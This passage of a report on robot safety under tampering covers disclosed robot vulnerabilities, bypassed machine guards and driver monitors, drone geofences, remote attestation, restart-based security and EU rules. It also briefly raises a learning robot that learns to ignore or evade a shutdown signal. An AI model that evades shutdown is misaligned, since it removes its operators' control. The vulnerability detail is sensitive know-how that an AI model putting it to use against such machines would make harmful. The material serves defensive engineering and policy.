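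Makris and Finisterre contacted Unitree in May 2025, but by their account the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after they published the flaw, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would distribute them soon.

In August 2026, another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed two new ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the humanoid. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that one requires access to the robot's network and the other starts from Bluetooth range. Both give an intruder full privileges on the computer that controls the robot's movement. The Bluetooth attack relied on Unitree's cloud service, which mistakenly gave a robot's key to any customer who asked for it, without checking that they owned the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) rates the severity of the network flaw at 8.7 out of 10,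 and its *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) rates the Bluetooth flaw at 7.7.

Laflamme also showed that one G1 could infect another, but he tested this with only two robots in one room. How far an infection would spread through a warehouse is unknown.

*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do, which includes disabling collision detection "and other safety checks" on a robot that weighs about 90 pounds. Paganini does not report that Laflamme tried this. If Laflamme is right, those checks depend on the computer he took over, which is the weakest of the arrangements compared earlier. Neither Paganini nor The Hacker News mentions a separate safety controller, so it is unclear whether anything else would stop the robot if the checks were disabled.

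People with physical access to a G1 have other ways to get into its system. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found exposed debugging connections in its hardware, which matter more for an owner or a thief than for someone nearby who can't touch the device.

Unitree handled Laflamme's report much better than the one in 2025. It fixed the cloud service before he published, and he praised the company's cooperation. The Bluetooth attack now requires an account linked to the target robot, or a key that the attacker had obtained earlier. But on 24 October 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed a critical flaw in versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4 of the Go2, with no known attacks.

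### An emergency stop open to strangers

Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot. INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (July 2026) described three serious flaws in the robot's control app. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensor settings and operate its emergency stop, all without a password. Another let an intruder join a session unnoticed while the legitimate operator was connected. The third let an intruder disconnect the operator and prevent them from regaining control.

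These flaws let a stranger trigger the robot's emergency stop when there is no danger, and an intruder who has cut off the operator can presumably also block the operator's stop command. A physical button that breaks the motor circuit would still work in the second case, if someone could get close enough to press it. INCIBE does not mention whether the Vision 60 has such a button or any other safety function that the app cannot affect.

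INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (October 2025) warned that an attacker could imitate the operator's tablet and take full control of the robot, because the robot neither encrypted its commands nor checked who had sent them. It rated this flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker with physical access could also plug equipment into the robot's ports and join its internal network.

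The table gives the affected versions and fixes for these robots.

| Robot and year of disclosure | Affected versions | Fix | Separate safety function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiR100, 2020 | 2.8.1.1 and earlier | None listed by GCVE | Present, but an intruder could reprogram it |
| Unitree Go2, B2, G1 and H1, 2025 | Firmware in use on 20 September 2025 | Mostly complete by 29 September 2025, according to Unitree | Not reported |
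| Vision 60, 2025 | 0.27.2 | None reported on 17 October 2025 | Not reported |
| Vision 60, 2026 | App version 5.5.0 | None reported on 27 July 2026 | Not reported |
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Firmware up to 1.5.2 | Cloud service corrected in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 reportedly blocks the attack | Not reported |

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September 2026 and that Laflamme has not checked the fix himself.

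The last column has many gaps because security researchers usually stop once they have full control of the main computer. For safety engineers, the important test is whether an independent mechanism still prevents unsafe behavior after that. A researcher could check this on a test stand by commanding an unsafe speed from the captured computer and recording whether any such mechanism intervenes. The red team in the helicopter trials did something similar when it started inside the camera's partition and tried to get out.

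### Household robots and a count of known flaws

The same weaknesses occur in much cheaper machines. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) assesses a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI agent did most of the analysis under human guidance, starting with only the name of each product and access to the product itself. It found 38 vulnerabilities, 16 of them critical. IOActive sells security assessments, so it benefits from alarming results, but the findings are specific.

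All lawnmowers of this model shared the same built-in login details. From one lawnmower, the agent reached the manufacturer's server, listed 267 connected machines and confirmed that it could send commands to any of them. The wearable exoskeleton accepted motor commands without authentication from up to 70 metres away. An attacker could also switch off the suction that holds the window-cleaning robot to the glass.

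IOActive does not report whether separate safety functions would have limited the harm. A robot lawnmower normally stops its blades when someone lifts it, but IOActive does not say whether a remote command could override that. Makers of window-cleaning robots usually supply a safety rope, which no command can switch off. If the owner has attached it properly, the robot hangs from the rope instead of falling into the street.

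Individual cases don't show how common such flaws are. On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of flaws that have already been disclosed in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports the first results, which use data up to 16 November:

- Of 1,134 records that the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe weaknesses that attackers can use over a network or from nearby. Only 8 require someone to touch the hardware.
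- Of 255 records about robots in particular, 167 (65.5%) need neither a login nor any action by the user.
- The group found evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255 robot records (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software.
- It judged that 81 of the 255 (31.8%) could seriously affect physical safety. This is the group's own assessment of possible effects, and it does not mean that 81 attacks took place.

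These are shares of disclosed flaws, so they don't measure the proportion of robots that are vulnerable. They also depend on which robots researchers study. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are available and affordable. If no fix is known, the manufacturer may have made one without announcing it.

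The count of 8 is especially easy to misread. Physical attacks on chips are common in the research literature, as the RP2350 challenge showed, and an owner can alter a machine without anyone filing a vulnerability report. A database of disclosed flaws therefore provides almost no information about tampering by owners and operators.

### Machine guards that cost time

This kind of tampering has the longest history in factories. Many machines have an interlocked guard, a gate with a switch that stops the machine when somebody opens it. In a survey published in 2006 by the federation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or some of the time. The federation attributed about a quarter of accidents at machines to this bypassing.

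Specialists' estimates are less reliable than a count by inspectors would be, and these figures are two decades old and cover one industry in one country. But inspectors can undercount too, because workers can restore a guard before an announced visit. Even if the true share were a third of the estimate, it would be far higher than any plausible share of machines controlled by a remote intruder.

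The formula from earlier, *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*, shows how much bypassing at this rate reduces a guard's reliability. Suppose people bypass 37% of guards, each for an average of a tenth of its working time. Then *q* is 0.037. If the electronics fail once in 1,000 demands, the effective failure probability is about 0.038, or 38 times the design value. The tenth is an assumption, because the 37% figure doesn't include how long each guard was bypassed. But electronic failure would be the larger problem only if those guards were bypassed for less than about 0.3% of their working time.

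Workers tend to tamper with guards that get in the way of tasks the designer didn't consider, such as clearing a jam, cleaning a roller, or watching a cutting tool closely while setting it up. They rarely object to guards as such. If a machine jams 20 times in a shift and the guard adds 90 seconds to each stop and restart, the worker loses half an hour. A worker with a production target notices that loss on every shift, while a serious accident may never happen to him. Supervisors may also benefit from the faster output, which gives them a reason not to look closely.

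Before building a machine, designers can list every task, including repairs and cleaning, and ask whether defeating the guard would make it quicker or easier. If it would, a special operating mode may be a better remedy than a stronger lock. In this mode, the machine runs slowly with the gate open and moves only while the worker holds down a button. The worker can then see what he is doing and has less reason to disable the guard.

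### Faster bicycles and scooters

In the European Union, the motor of an ordinary electric bicycle must stop assisting at 25 km/h. Shops sell devices that raise this limit, typically by making the motor controller register a speed below the real one. The limiting code remains intact, just as the monitor's code did when someone halved the rover's stored wheel diameter. Speed limits for electric scooters differ between countries, and owners of some models have found ways to change the setting that controls the limit.

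Removing a bicycle's 25 km/h limit and riding at 45 km/h cuts a 10-kilometre commute from 24 minutes to a little over 13. At the higher speed, the bicycle and rider have 3.2 times the kinetic energy and need about 3.2 times the braking distance on the same brakes. Pedestrians bear part of this extra risk, although only the rider saves time.

The share of altered bicycles found in police checks is probably higher than the share on the road, because officers tend to stop riders who seem to be going too fast. A better estimate would come from checking every bicycle at randomly chosen places and times, preferably by measuring the speed at which the motor cuts out.

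### Cars that check whether the driver is paying attention

Many cars can steer and brake by themselves on some roads but need a driver who is ready to take over. Driver monitoring systems check that the driver is ready. Some detect small movements of the steering wheel, and others use a camera to follow the driver's eyes. When the driver seems inattentive, the car issues warnings and eventually stops assisting.

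Some drivers find warnings to keep their hands on the wheel annoying, and sellers have offered devices to silence them. In 2018 the US road safety agency, NHTSA, told the company behind Autopilot Buddy to stop selling it. The device attached to a Tesla steering wheel and made the car register a hand on the wheel even if there was none. In 2021 engineers at the magazine *Consumer Reports* got a Tesla to drive around a closed track with nobody in the driver's seat. Their test showed that the car's monitoring system at the time could be fooled, but not how many owners fooled it. Sales of such devices would not show this either, since a buyer may use one daily or never.

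Defeating driver monitoring is unusual because it removes a person rather than a component from the safety system. The car behaves normally until it meets something it cannot handle, and the software then hands control to someone who may be asleep. No test of the car's electronics would have revealed the fault.

### Drone geofences and a manufacturer's change of policy

For years DJI, the largest maker of small drones, used geofences to keep its drones away from airports and other sensitive places. From about 2017, hobbyists and at least one company offered modifications that removed the restriction for owners who wanted to fly there anyway. Some of these owners had legitimate reasons. Firefighters, surveyors and news crews often had official permission to fly in a restricted area but still had to get DJI to unlock the drone, which could delay them when time was short.

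In January 2025, DJI removed the geofences that had kept its drones out of restricted areas in the United States. It replaced its own no-fly zones with data from the Federal Aviation Administration, and its app now shows a warning that the pilot can dismiss. DJI had already made a similar change in much of Europe, and argued that pilots are responsible for their flights. Critics replied that geofences mainly stop people who don't know the rules, and that a warning is easy to ignore. The announcement came four days after a small drone struck a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles, although DJI had planned the change earlier.

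In this case, the manufacturer itself made a safety check advisory, and it could apply the change to its drones through ordinary software updates, without any tampering. Signatures and rollback counters do not prevent this, because they are designed to accept updates from the manufacturer. A regulator or insurer who relies on a check therefore needs to know who has the authority to withdraw it, as well as how hard it is to break.

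Owners also sometimes alter a device to make it safer. Mayoral-Vilches advised people with Unitree robots to use isolated Wi-Fi networks and switch off Bluetooth, and told IEEE Spectrum, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real." Locks that stop owners from making a device faster also stop them from repairing flaws that the manufacturer has ignored. This conflict is central to the dispute over repair rights.

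### Lost protection, false stops and hostile use

The consequences of tampering depend largely on what happens to the safety check. Often the check disappears without any warning, and the machine continues to work as before, or better. This is true of the altered bicycle, the bypassed guard and the MiR100 with a rewritten safety program. It would also have been true of the refinery if the intruders had wanted to use TRITON to remove its protection and had succeeded. Nobody has a reason to call a technician, so the check may be missing for months.

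In other cases the machine stops when there is no danger. This happened in the refinery's shutdowns, and it would happen if a stranger used the Vision 60's emergency stop. People notice a false stop at once, and one robot standing on a pavement does little harm, but stopping a whole fleet can do more. If 1% of 10,000 delivery robots are crossing a road at any moment, a command that stops them all leaves about 100 standing in traffic.

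False stops can also lead to lost protection, because after several unexplained shutdowns a manager under pressure to restart may conclude that the safety system is faulty and order someone to bypass it. An intruder could cause such shutdowns deliberately to get staff to disable a check that the intruder could not defeat. Dragos warned that even a harmless but noticeable change to a safety system can make operators doubt it. The refinery's owner was right to investigate, but did so only after repeated failures.

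The most aggressive way to misuse a safety function is to turn it against the machine or the people near it. A safety check must be able to override every other controller, so whoever controls it has the machine's most powerful command. An emergency stop that cuts a walking robot's motors on a staircase may make it fall on the person below. A drone that lands automatically when it enters a forbidden zone will also land if somebody feeds it a false position inside one. From 2016, satellite navigation receivers near the Kremlin often showed their location as Vnukovo airport, almost 30 kilometres away. Many analysts suspect that the false signals were meant to trigger the airport geofences built into drones. If so, the transmitter's operators used a safety mechanism as an air defence without altering the drones.

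Network connections make it harder to decide who may trigger a stop. On a factory floor, anyone should be able to press the red button, because a needless stop does little harm and the delay of entering a password could kill someone. Over a network, the same openness lets one stranger stop thousands of machines. A robot's designer can leave the physical button open to everyone and require authentication for remote stops. The robot can also slow down and stop by itself if it loses its connection to the operator, so an intruder who blocks the operator's command only makes the robot stop. A drone would need a different response, since it may lose contact over a bad place to land.

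## Detecting tampering and reaching a safe state

A robot may drive normally for months after someone has removed its speed check, so its operator needs a way to detect the change before it causes an accident. Remote attestation is a protocol in which a device sends an outside party, the verifier, evidence of what software it is running. For the delivery robot, the verifier might be a server in the operator's office. The robot also needs a planned response in case the evidence fails the verifier's check. This response must suit the device, because one that is safe for a robot arm could kill someone if used in a drone or an insulin pump.

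### Remote attestation, message by message

De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, describe the usual exchange for small microcontrollers:

1. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
2. The robot computes an authentication code over the challenge and its whole program memory, using a secret key.
3. The robot sends the code to the verifier.
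4. The verifier, which has the same key and a copy of the genuine firmware, does the same calculation and compares the results.

In symbols, the robot's reply is

reply = MAC<sub>*K*</sub>(challenge || program memory)

where *K* is the key and MAC stands for message authentication code. Changing one byte of the firmware changes the reply. So does changing the challenge, so malware cannot reuse an old reply.

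Even with a fresh challenge, malware could keep a copy of the genuine firmware in spare memory and calculate the right reply from that. Protecting the key in hardware prevents this. In VRASED, the design that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon extend, only a routine in permanent memory can read the key, and a small circuit resets the chip if any other software tries. The routine always measures the real program memory, so malware can get a valid code only for what that memory contains, including the malware itself. The circuit also blocks changes to that memory during the measurement, so malware cannot move from a part the routine has not reached to one it has already measured.

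Measured boot records the software a chip started, whereas this exchange checks the contents of program memory at the time of the request. It does not check data memory, so the robot's speed limit has to be stored in the measured region. The threat model also excludes attackers who alter the circuit or inject faults.

The measurement is slow on cheap chips. *ERASMUS* (Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik, 2017) reports a time of 7 seconds for 10 kilobytes on an 8-megahertz device. VRASED needs 3.6 million processor cycles for 4 kilobytes, or just under half a second at the same speed. If nothing may interrupt the measurement and the safety check shares the processor, a rover moving at 2 m/s travels 14 metres unsupervised during the 7-second measurement and 0.9 metres during VRASED's. On a faster, 1-gigahertz board, Carpent and colleagues measured 10 megabytes in 0.29 seconds. The robot should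 also authenticate each request before it starts measuring, so that a stranger can't keep it busy with false requests.

### Evidence about the data a program used

Genuine firmware can still do the wrong thing if an intruder corrupts its data. *DIALED* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and Tsudik, 2021) illustrates this with a medicine pump whose program checks that each dose is below 10 units. An overlong command can make the processor jump past that check. Control-flow attestation detects the jump because the device includes a log of the program's path in its evidence.

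Another attack leaves both the code and the program's path through it unchanged. A faulty routine for storing settings lets an intruder overwrite the number that selects which output the program switches on. The dose passes the check and the program runs its normal steps, but no medicine comes out.

DIALED, a system for the cheapest microcontrollers, also logs the program's inputs, meaning anything the program reads from outside its own working area, such as a sensor reading or a network message. The verifier already has the code, so it can rerun the program with the logged inputs and find the step where a value went wrong. An earlier system, OAT, relied on programmers to mark the critical variables, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues object that these are the same programmers who wrote the bugs.

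DIALED's hardware support adds 16% to the logic and 6% to the registers of a small microcontroller, the same as for control-flow evidence alone. Among earlier designs that covered both kinds of attack with dedicated circuits, the one with the lowest overhead added 84% to the logic and 308% to the registers. The researchers tested DIALED on a syringe pump, a fire sensor and an ultrasonic distance sensor. Logging the path accounted for most of the increase in program size and running time, and logging the inputs added a further 1% to 20%.

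The method suits short routines with few inputs, such as the delivery robot's speed comparison. It doesn't suit the robot's navigation software, because the log would have to contain every camera image. The verifier also can detect a missed dose only afterwards, and malware that controls the network connection can withhold the log. *Control-flow auditing* addresses this last problem. In the designs that *Boosting Device Utilization in Control Flow Auditing* (2026) tries to speed up, protected hardware makes the device send its evidence, for example whenever the log is full. *RunPBA* (2025) builds runtime attestation from security features that Arm designed for its microcontrollers, so manufacturers could avoid adding a custom circuit.

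### Tampering between two checks

Suppose the operator's server attests the delivery robot once an hour, and an intruder removes the robot's speed limit for 10 minutes before restoring the original firmware. If the 10 minutes fall at random, the chance that they include a check is one in six. If the intruder knows the schedule and starts just after a check, the chance is zero.

Sending the requests at unpredictable times does not solve the problem. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon point out that malware can watch the channel that carries requests to the robot and erase itself when one arrives.

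ERASMUS avoids this warning by having the device measure itself, using a clock that software cannot alter. The device can store the results in ordinary memory until the verifier collects them, because malware without the key cannot forge a result and a missing result is a sign of tampering. Collecting them took 0.015 milliseconds of the 1-gigahertz processor's time. The operator chooses how often the device measures itself, which determines which modifications leave a trace, and how often the verifier collects the results, which determines how long a trace goes unread. A robot that measures itself every hour but reports once a day could keep driving for almost a day after a measurement had recorded the missing limit.

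Carpent and colleagues also suggest deriving irregular intervals from the secret key, so that malware cannot predict them. How much this helps depends on the shortest interval allowed, because an intruder can probably tell when a measurement has just ended. A processor that does nothing else for several seconds is easy to notice. The table gives the chance of catching one 10-minute modification.

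| Time between measurements | Modification at a random time | Modification just after a measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Always 60 minutes | 17% | 0% |
| Random, 30 to 90 minutes | 17% | 0% |
| Random, 0 to 120 minutes | 16% | 8% |
| A 1-in-60 chance every minute | 15% | 15% |
| Always 9 minutes | 100% | 100% |

If a check has a 1-in-60 chance of running each minute, an intruder cannot pick a safer time to tamper. Someone who removes the speed limit for 10 minutes every day has a 57% chance of leaving a trace within five days and a 90% chance within two weeks. Random checks are therefore useful against an owner who speeds every evening, but not against someone who needs only one attack.

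If each measurement takes 7 seconds, measuring every 9 minutes uses 1.3% of the processor's time, which is acceptable if the robot can stand still for 7 seconds. Catching faster malware this way takes much more processor time. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider malware that needs a million cycles, an eighth of a second at 8 megahertz, to enter, act and erase itself. To be sure of catching it, a chip that spends 3.6 million cycles on each measurement would have less than 22% of its time left for useful work. They add that malware might need far fewer cycles just to switch an output on.

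RATA is a circuit that records when program memory last changed. No software can alter the record, and the attestation reply covers it. If malware erases itself by restoring the original firmware, that changes program memory too, so the circuit updates the record. The verifier compares the recorded time with that of the last authorised update. One version of RATA needs a reliable clock in the device. The other records the verifier's latest challenge instead of a time, and the verifier looks up when it sent that challenge. In most cases the device no longer has to measure its whole memory for each request, so attestation takes the same short time regardless of firmware size.

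RATA has to be part of the chip from the start, and it doesn't cover data memory. The record also changes at every restart, because someone might have used a cable to rewrite the memory while the device was off. An operator whose robots restart every night therefore has to account for each restart before treating a new record as evidence of tampering.

Time-critical work makes any measurement schedule harder to keep. If a robot may abort a measurement when it has to brake, malware can abort every measurement and falsely claim that traffic forced the robot to brake. ERASMUS can postpone an aborted measurement to the end of a fixed window, but Carpent and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier still needs another way to judge whether each abort was justified. Measuring only while the robot is parked would avoid the conflict, but an intruder would then know exactly when to restore the original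 firmware to escape detection.

The maximum age of evidence is a policy choice. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study of vehicles that communicate with roadside equipment, makes the deadline depend on the physical situation. A delivery robot in a locked garage might reasonably rely on an hour-old result, but one about to cross a road might need a result from the last few seconds. Checking the robots in a fleet at different times creates another gap. *TOCTOU Resilient Attestation for IoT Networks (Full Version)* (2025) treats the time between the earliest and latest check as a period in which an infection can go unseen. Malware could infect a robot that has just passed while the verifier is still checking the others.

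### Devices that check one another

All these methods need a verifier, and one server that checks 10,000 robots is an attractive target. The robots may also work where they cannot reach it, such as a mine. In SAFEd, which Visintin, Conti and Toffalini (2019), in *SAFEd*, designed for networks of mixed devices, any device can check any other. The devices store one another's expected fingerprints, with several copies of each on randomly chosen members of the network. If robot A checks robot B, the steps are as follows:

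1. A sends B a challenge.
2. Code in B's secure world (the part of the chip that TrustZone protects) measures B's ordinary software and returns the fingerprint.
3. A asks the network for B's expected fingerprint and receives, for example, three copies.
4. A takes the most common answer as correct and compares it with B's reply. If they differ, the network isolates B. It also treats as infected any device whose copy disagreed with the majority.
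5. If a copy is missing, A replaces it from the others.

Each device keeps addresses for only a few others, at increasing distances around a ring, so a search among 10,000 devices takes about 13 steps. In a simulation of that size with three copies of each fingerprint, a complete check took about one second, and no device stored more than 25 fingerprints. The researchers also made 20% of the simulated devices lose all their stored fingerprints every 10 seconds, and the network recovered 99.9% of the fingerprints. The timings used in the simulation came from real hardware, a set of four Raspberry Pi computers.

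The results support the claim that the scheme can grow and survive lost data. They are weaker evidence about deliberate attacks, because the design assumes that every secure world stays intact. Visintin and colleagues write that the vote works as long as at least half the devices are healthy. With only three copies, that is too optimistic if an intruder gets into the secure worlds. If 30% of the devices return the same false fingerprint, at least two of the three copies will be false in about 22% of checks, and the network will isolate a healthy robot or accept an altered one.

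A robot's neighbours would also isolate it after a routine software update, because its new firmware would no longer match its stored fingerprint. Visintin and colleagues leave this case to future work and suggest replacing the old devices gradually or adding a protocol that updates the fingerprints too.

### What a device should do after a bad result

A device can respond to tampering by stopping, continuing with reduced function, carrying on as before, restarting from clean code, or leaving the fleet, and it can combine some of these responses. Leaving the fleet isolates a robot so that it can't send false data to the others, but the robot can still move. The table compares the responses for four devices.

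| Response | Robot arm | Drone in flight | Car on a motorway | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Usually safe if brakes hold the arm and its load | It falls | Other cars may hit it | Tolerable briefly, dangerous within hours |
| Reduced function | Slow movement to release a load or a trapped person | Land nearby | Slow down and leave the traffic lane | Steady background dose only |
| Continued operation | Rarely justified | Only as far as a landing place | Only as far as a safe stopping place | Only under an intact dose limit, with an alarm |
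| Restart | Safe with the brakes on | Only if a backup keeps it level | Only if a backup steers and brakes | Usually safe if short |
| Exclusion from the fleet | Protects other machines, but the arm must still stop | Other drones must keep clear of it | Blocks remote commands, but the car still needs a driver or backup | Blocks remote commands while insulin continues |

A stationary robot arm with its brakes on has little energy left to hurt anyone, but an arm that releases its gripper when the power fails may drop an engine block, and one that freezes while pressing someone against a wall keeps them trapped. A drone that cut its motors 50 metres up would, ignoring air resistance, fall for about three seconds and hit the ground at 31 m/s.

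For a car, the danger comes mostly from other traffic. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), it travels 90 metres during a three-second restart, and if it stops in the fast lane, every driver behind it has to notice in time. Driving for another half-minute to reach the hard shoulder may be safer, provided the steering and braking systems are still trustworthy.

Shutting down a device can also cause harm, as with an insulin pump. Many pump users with type 1 diabetes have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so they can become seriously ill within hours if the pump stops. But a large overdose can kill them by lowering their blood sugar too far. A reasonable response to tampering is to block large doses, continue a steady background dose that a separate, simple controller limits, and sound an alarm so that the user can check their blood sugar and inject insulin by hand if necessary.

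The right safe state depends as much on which part failed attestation as on the type of device. If the delivery robot's navigation software has changed but its separate safety chip passes, the robot can drive slowly to the kerb under the chip's supervision. If the safety chip itself fails, an intruder's program may be receiving the command to drive slowly, so cutting the motors in hardware is the better choice.

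The response also has to be acceptable when the alarm is false. Memory faults and repairs that a workshop forgot to report can both cause false alarms. With 10,000 robots and hourly checks, the operator runs 240,000 checks a day. If one check in 100,000 raises a false alarm, that makes 2.4 false alarms a day. If people tamper with one robot in ten each year, as in the earlier example, and the checks find every case, there are also about 2.7 real alarms a day, so nearly half of all alarms are false. With only one real case a year, more than 99.8% would be false. A robot that waits needlessly at the kerb misses a delivery, but when tampering is that rare, a rule that made drones cut their motors at every alarm would mostly crash healthy aircraft.

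### Restarting before an intruder can do damage

A machine can also restart on a schedule, without waiting for anyone to detect an intruder. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, rely on physical inertia. An intruder can change a computer's software in a fraction of a second but cannot heat a warehouse or move a heavy machine as fast. If the computer always restarts from clean code before the machine can reach a dangerous state, the intruder never has enough time. The cycle works like this:

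1. The computer restarts and loads its software from read-only memory, with its network and debugging connections off.
2. A simple safety controller runs the machine. Meanwhile, another routine calculates how long the machine would stay safe under the worst possible commands.
3. The computer sends that time to a separate timer chip, which accepts one setting per restart and then ignores the computer.
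4. The connections open and the main controller takes over. From this moment the designers assume that an intruder may have full control.
5. The timer runs out and restarts the computer through a wire to its reset pin.

The calculated time must meet two conditions. The machine must stay within its safety limits until the restart is *complete*, because the motors keep following the last command while the computer is down. The safety controller must also be able to recover the machine from wherever it is at that point.

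The rover from the stopping-distance example shows how the deadline shrinks. Suppose its motors cannot exceed 2 m/s, a restart takes 0.4 seconds, and the safety controller needs 1.4 metres to stop. At a distance *D* from a wall, an intruder could at worst drive straight at it, so the restart must begin within

(*D* − 1.4)/2 − 0.4 seconds

This gives 3.9 seconds at 10 metres, 0.4 seconds at 3 metres and zero at 2.2 metres. If the rover is any closer, the safety controller has to keep control and back it away before the main controller can run.

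Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a laboratory helicopter (a pair of fans on a pivoting arm) and on a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30°C. The longest safe time was 1.23 seconds for the helicopter and 6,235 seconds, about an hour and three-quarters, for the warehouse. The main controller was available an estimated 99.9% of the time in the warehouse but only 64.3% on the helicopter, which spent the rest restarting or under the safety controller. These percentages are weighted averages over the states in which the researchers expected each system to operate.

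The researchers then imitated attackers who had already broken in. On the helicopter, one attack killed the control program and another fed it false readings, each starting at a random moment. The harshest attack switched off the fans as soon as the connections opened after every restart. The helicopter never hit the surface below, but under the harshest attack it made no progress because it spent nearly all its time restarting and recovering. In the warehouse, an attack turned on both heaters when it was 45°C outside, and the computer restarted before the room passed 30°C.

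These tests are good evidence for the central claim, since the physical limits held even though the intruder had complete control of the main computer. But the claim assumes that the read-only software contains no malicious code, that the sensor readings are accurate, and that nobody tampers with the hardware. Jamming or spoofing the sensors from outside defeats the method, and an owner could cut the wire to the reset pin. The method offers less for a delivery robot among pedestrians than for a machine that must keep running, because the nearest person is often within 2.2 metres and the robot's motors can stop during a restart.

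A restart doesn't remove the flaw that let the intruder in, so Abdi and colleagues shuffle the order in which programs start and run so that the same attack is harder to repeat. They also examine restarts at fixed intervals, for machines too fast for the full guarantee, and find that these can make damage more likely if attacks tend to succeed soon after start-up. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of causing damage in the first 20 seconds after a start and a 10% chance over the first hour. Restarting every 20 seconds gives the intruder 180 attempts an hour. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98<sup>180</sup>, or 97%.

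### Permission to keep running

Restarts limit how long an intruder can control a machine, but a stolen or misbehaving robot will run again after each one. An operator could send it a command to shut down, but Roy Sterritt argues in *Apoptotic Robotics* (2011) that a robot in hostile hands may never receive the command, and one that adapts its behaviour may learn to ignore it. He proposes that robots should shut down automatically unless they keep receiving a signal that allows them to continue.

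The name comes from apoptosis, the process by which the body's cells destroy themselves in an orderly way unless outside chemical signals prevent it. Sterritt calls shutdown by default "strong" apoptotic computing and shutdown on command "weak". He also allows a milder version in which the device goes to sleep instead of destroying itself. One of his examples is a NASA concept for a swarm of small spacecraft. If a worker craft behaves dangerously and cannot repair itself, the lead craft stops sending it permission, and another worker takes over its job.

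*Apoptotic Robotics* argues for the idea and reports no experiment, but it could be built from familiar parts. The operator's server could send the delivery robot a signed permission that includes its serial number and an expiry time. The safety chip would verify the permission and supply the steady signal that the motor drives need. If the server issues a permission only after a good attestation result, malware can't keep the robot running by discarding the attestation request, because the robot stops when its current permission expires.

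A device that shuts down by default still needs a tamper-proof part. If the main controller can set the clock back, the permission to run never expires, and if it can reach the motor drives another way, the permission doesn't matter. A learning robot that might ignore a shutdown command could also learn to avoid an expiry if it can alter the timer or the motor signal.

Sterritt does not discuss what happens when the signal fails to reach a healthy robot. If each permission lasts 10 minutes and the server renews it every minute, a robot can lose contact for 9 minutes without stopping. A thief who blocks the radio can drive it for up to 10 minutes, or 900 metres at 1.5 m/s. If each of 10,000 robots loses contact for longer than 9 minutes once a month, about 330 healthy robots stop every day. Making the permission last 24 hours would prevent nearly all of those stops, but a thief could then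 drive the robot for up to a day.

Anyone with a radio jammer can stop nearby devices that rely on short-lived permissions by blocking renewals until the permissions expire, without breaking any cryptography. A failure of the permission server would stop the whole fleet within 10 minutes, as would an intruder who turned the server off. Operators can reduce this risk by running several independent servers. For a drone with a 30-minute battery, the designer could require a 40-minute permission before take-off, so that it doesn't expire in the air. An insulin pump should not need permission to give its background dose.

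### Deciding on exits in advance

A robot's permission can expire halfway through an action. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article for factory engineers, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues that they should define and approve the exit from each action before a robot starts work. Physical actions are not indivisible, so stopping one midway may create a new danger. Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes a loss of authority from a fault or a hazard. A robot whose permission has expired may still be working properly, and its action may still be safe.

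Factories may already have some of the exits they need, defined by PackML (a standard set of operating states for packaging machines), ISA-88 (a standard for batch production), or valves that open or close when they lose power. Gill-Lakhowal advises engineers to check whether those definitions cover every action, and to document who approved each exit and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the motors.

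Under its list, the delivery robot might stop at once on a pavement, finish crossing if it is on a road, and keep its lid still if a customer is reaching inside. The list is then part of the trusted computing base and needs a signature like any other setting. Every exit that allows movement also needs a limit. If the robot may keep driving for as long as it appears to be on a road, an intruder who falsifies its position can keep it driving indefinitely. A hardware timer that allows 20 seconds for the crossing would prevent that.

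Gill-Lakhowal recommends testing the plan by withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing what the robot does with the approved exit. But random tests can miss rare situations. If the robot spends 1% of its time crossing roads, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 random tests will happen during a crossing. Engineers therefore also need to withdraw authorisation deliberately while the robot is halfway across a road on a closed track.

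## What laws and standards require, and the dispute over owners' access

European law has long required machines to have guards, emergency stops and designs that allow for careless users. From 20 January 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will also require manufacturers to protect safety software against deliberate changes. It replaces a directive from 2006 and covers factory robots and, most likely, delivery robots. Cars and aircraft have their own rules, and machines designed specially for military or police use are exempt.

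### Protection against corruption

Annex III of the regulation lists the safety requirements that a design must meet. Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", contains these:

- Connecting another device to the machine, by cable or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The manufacturer must identify the software and data that the machine needs to comply with the safety requirements, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Hardware that gives access to this software needs similar protection.
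- The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running.
- The machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and of any change to the software or its configuration.

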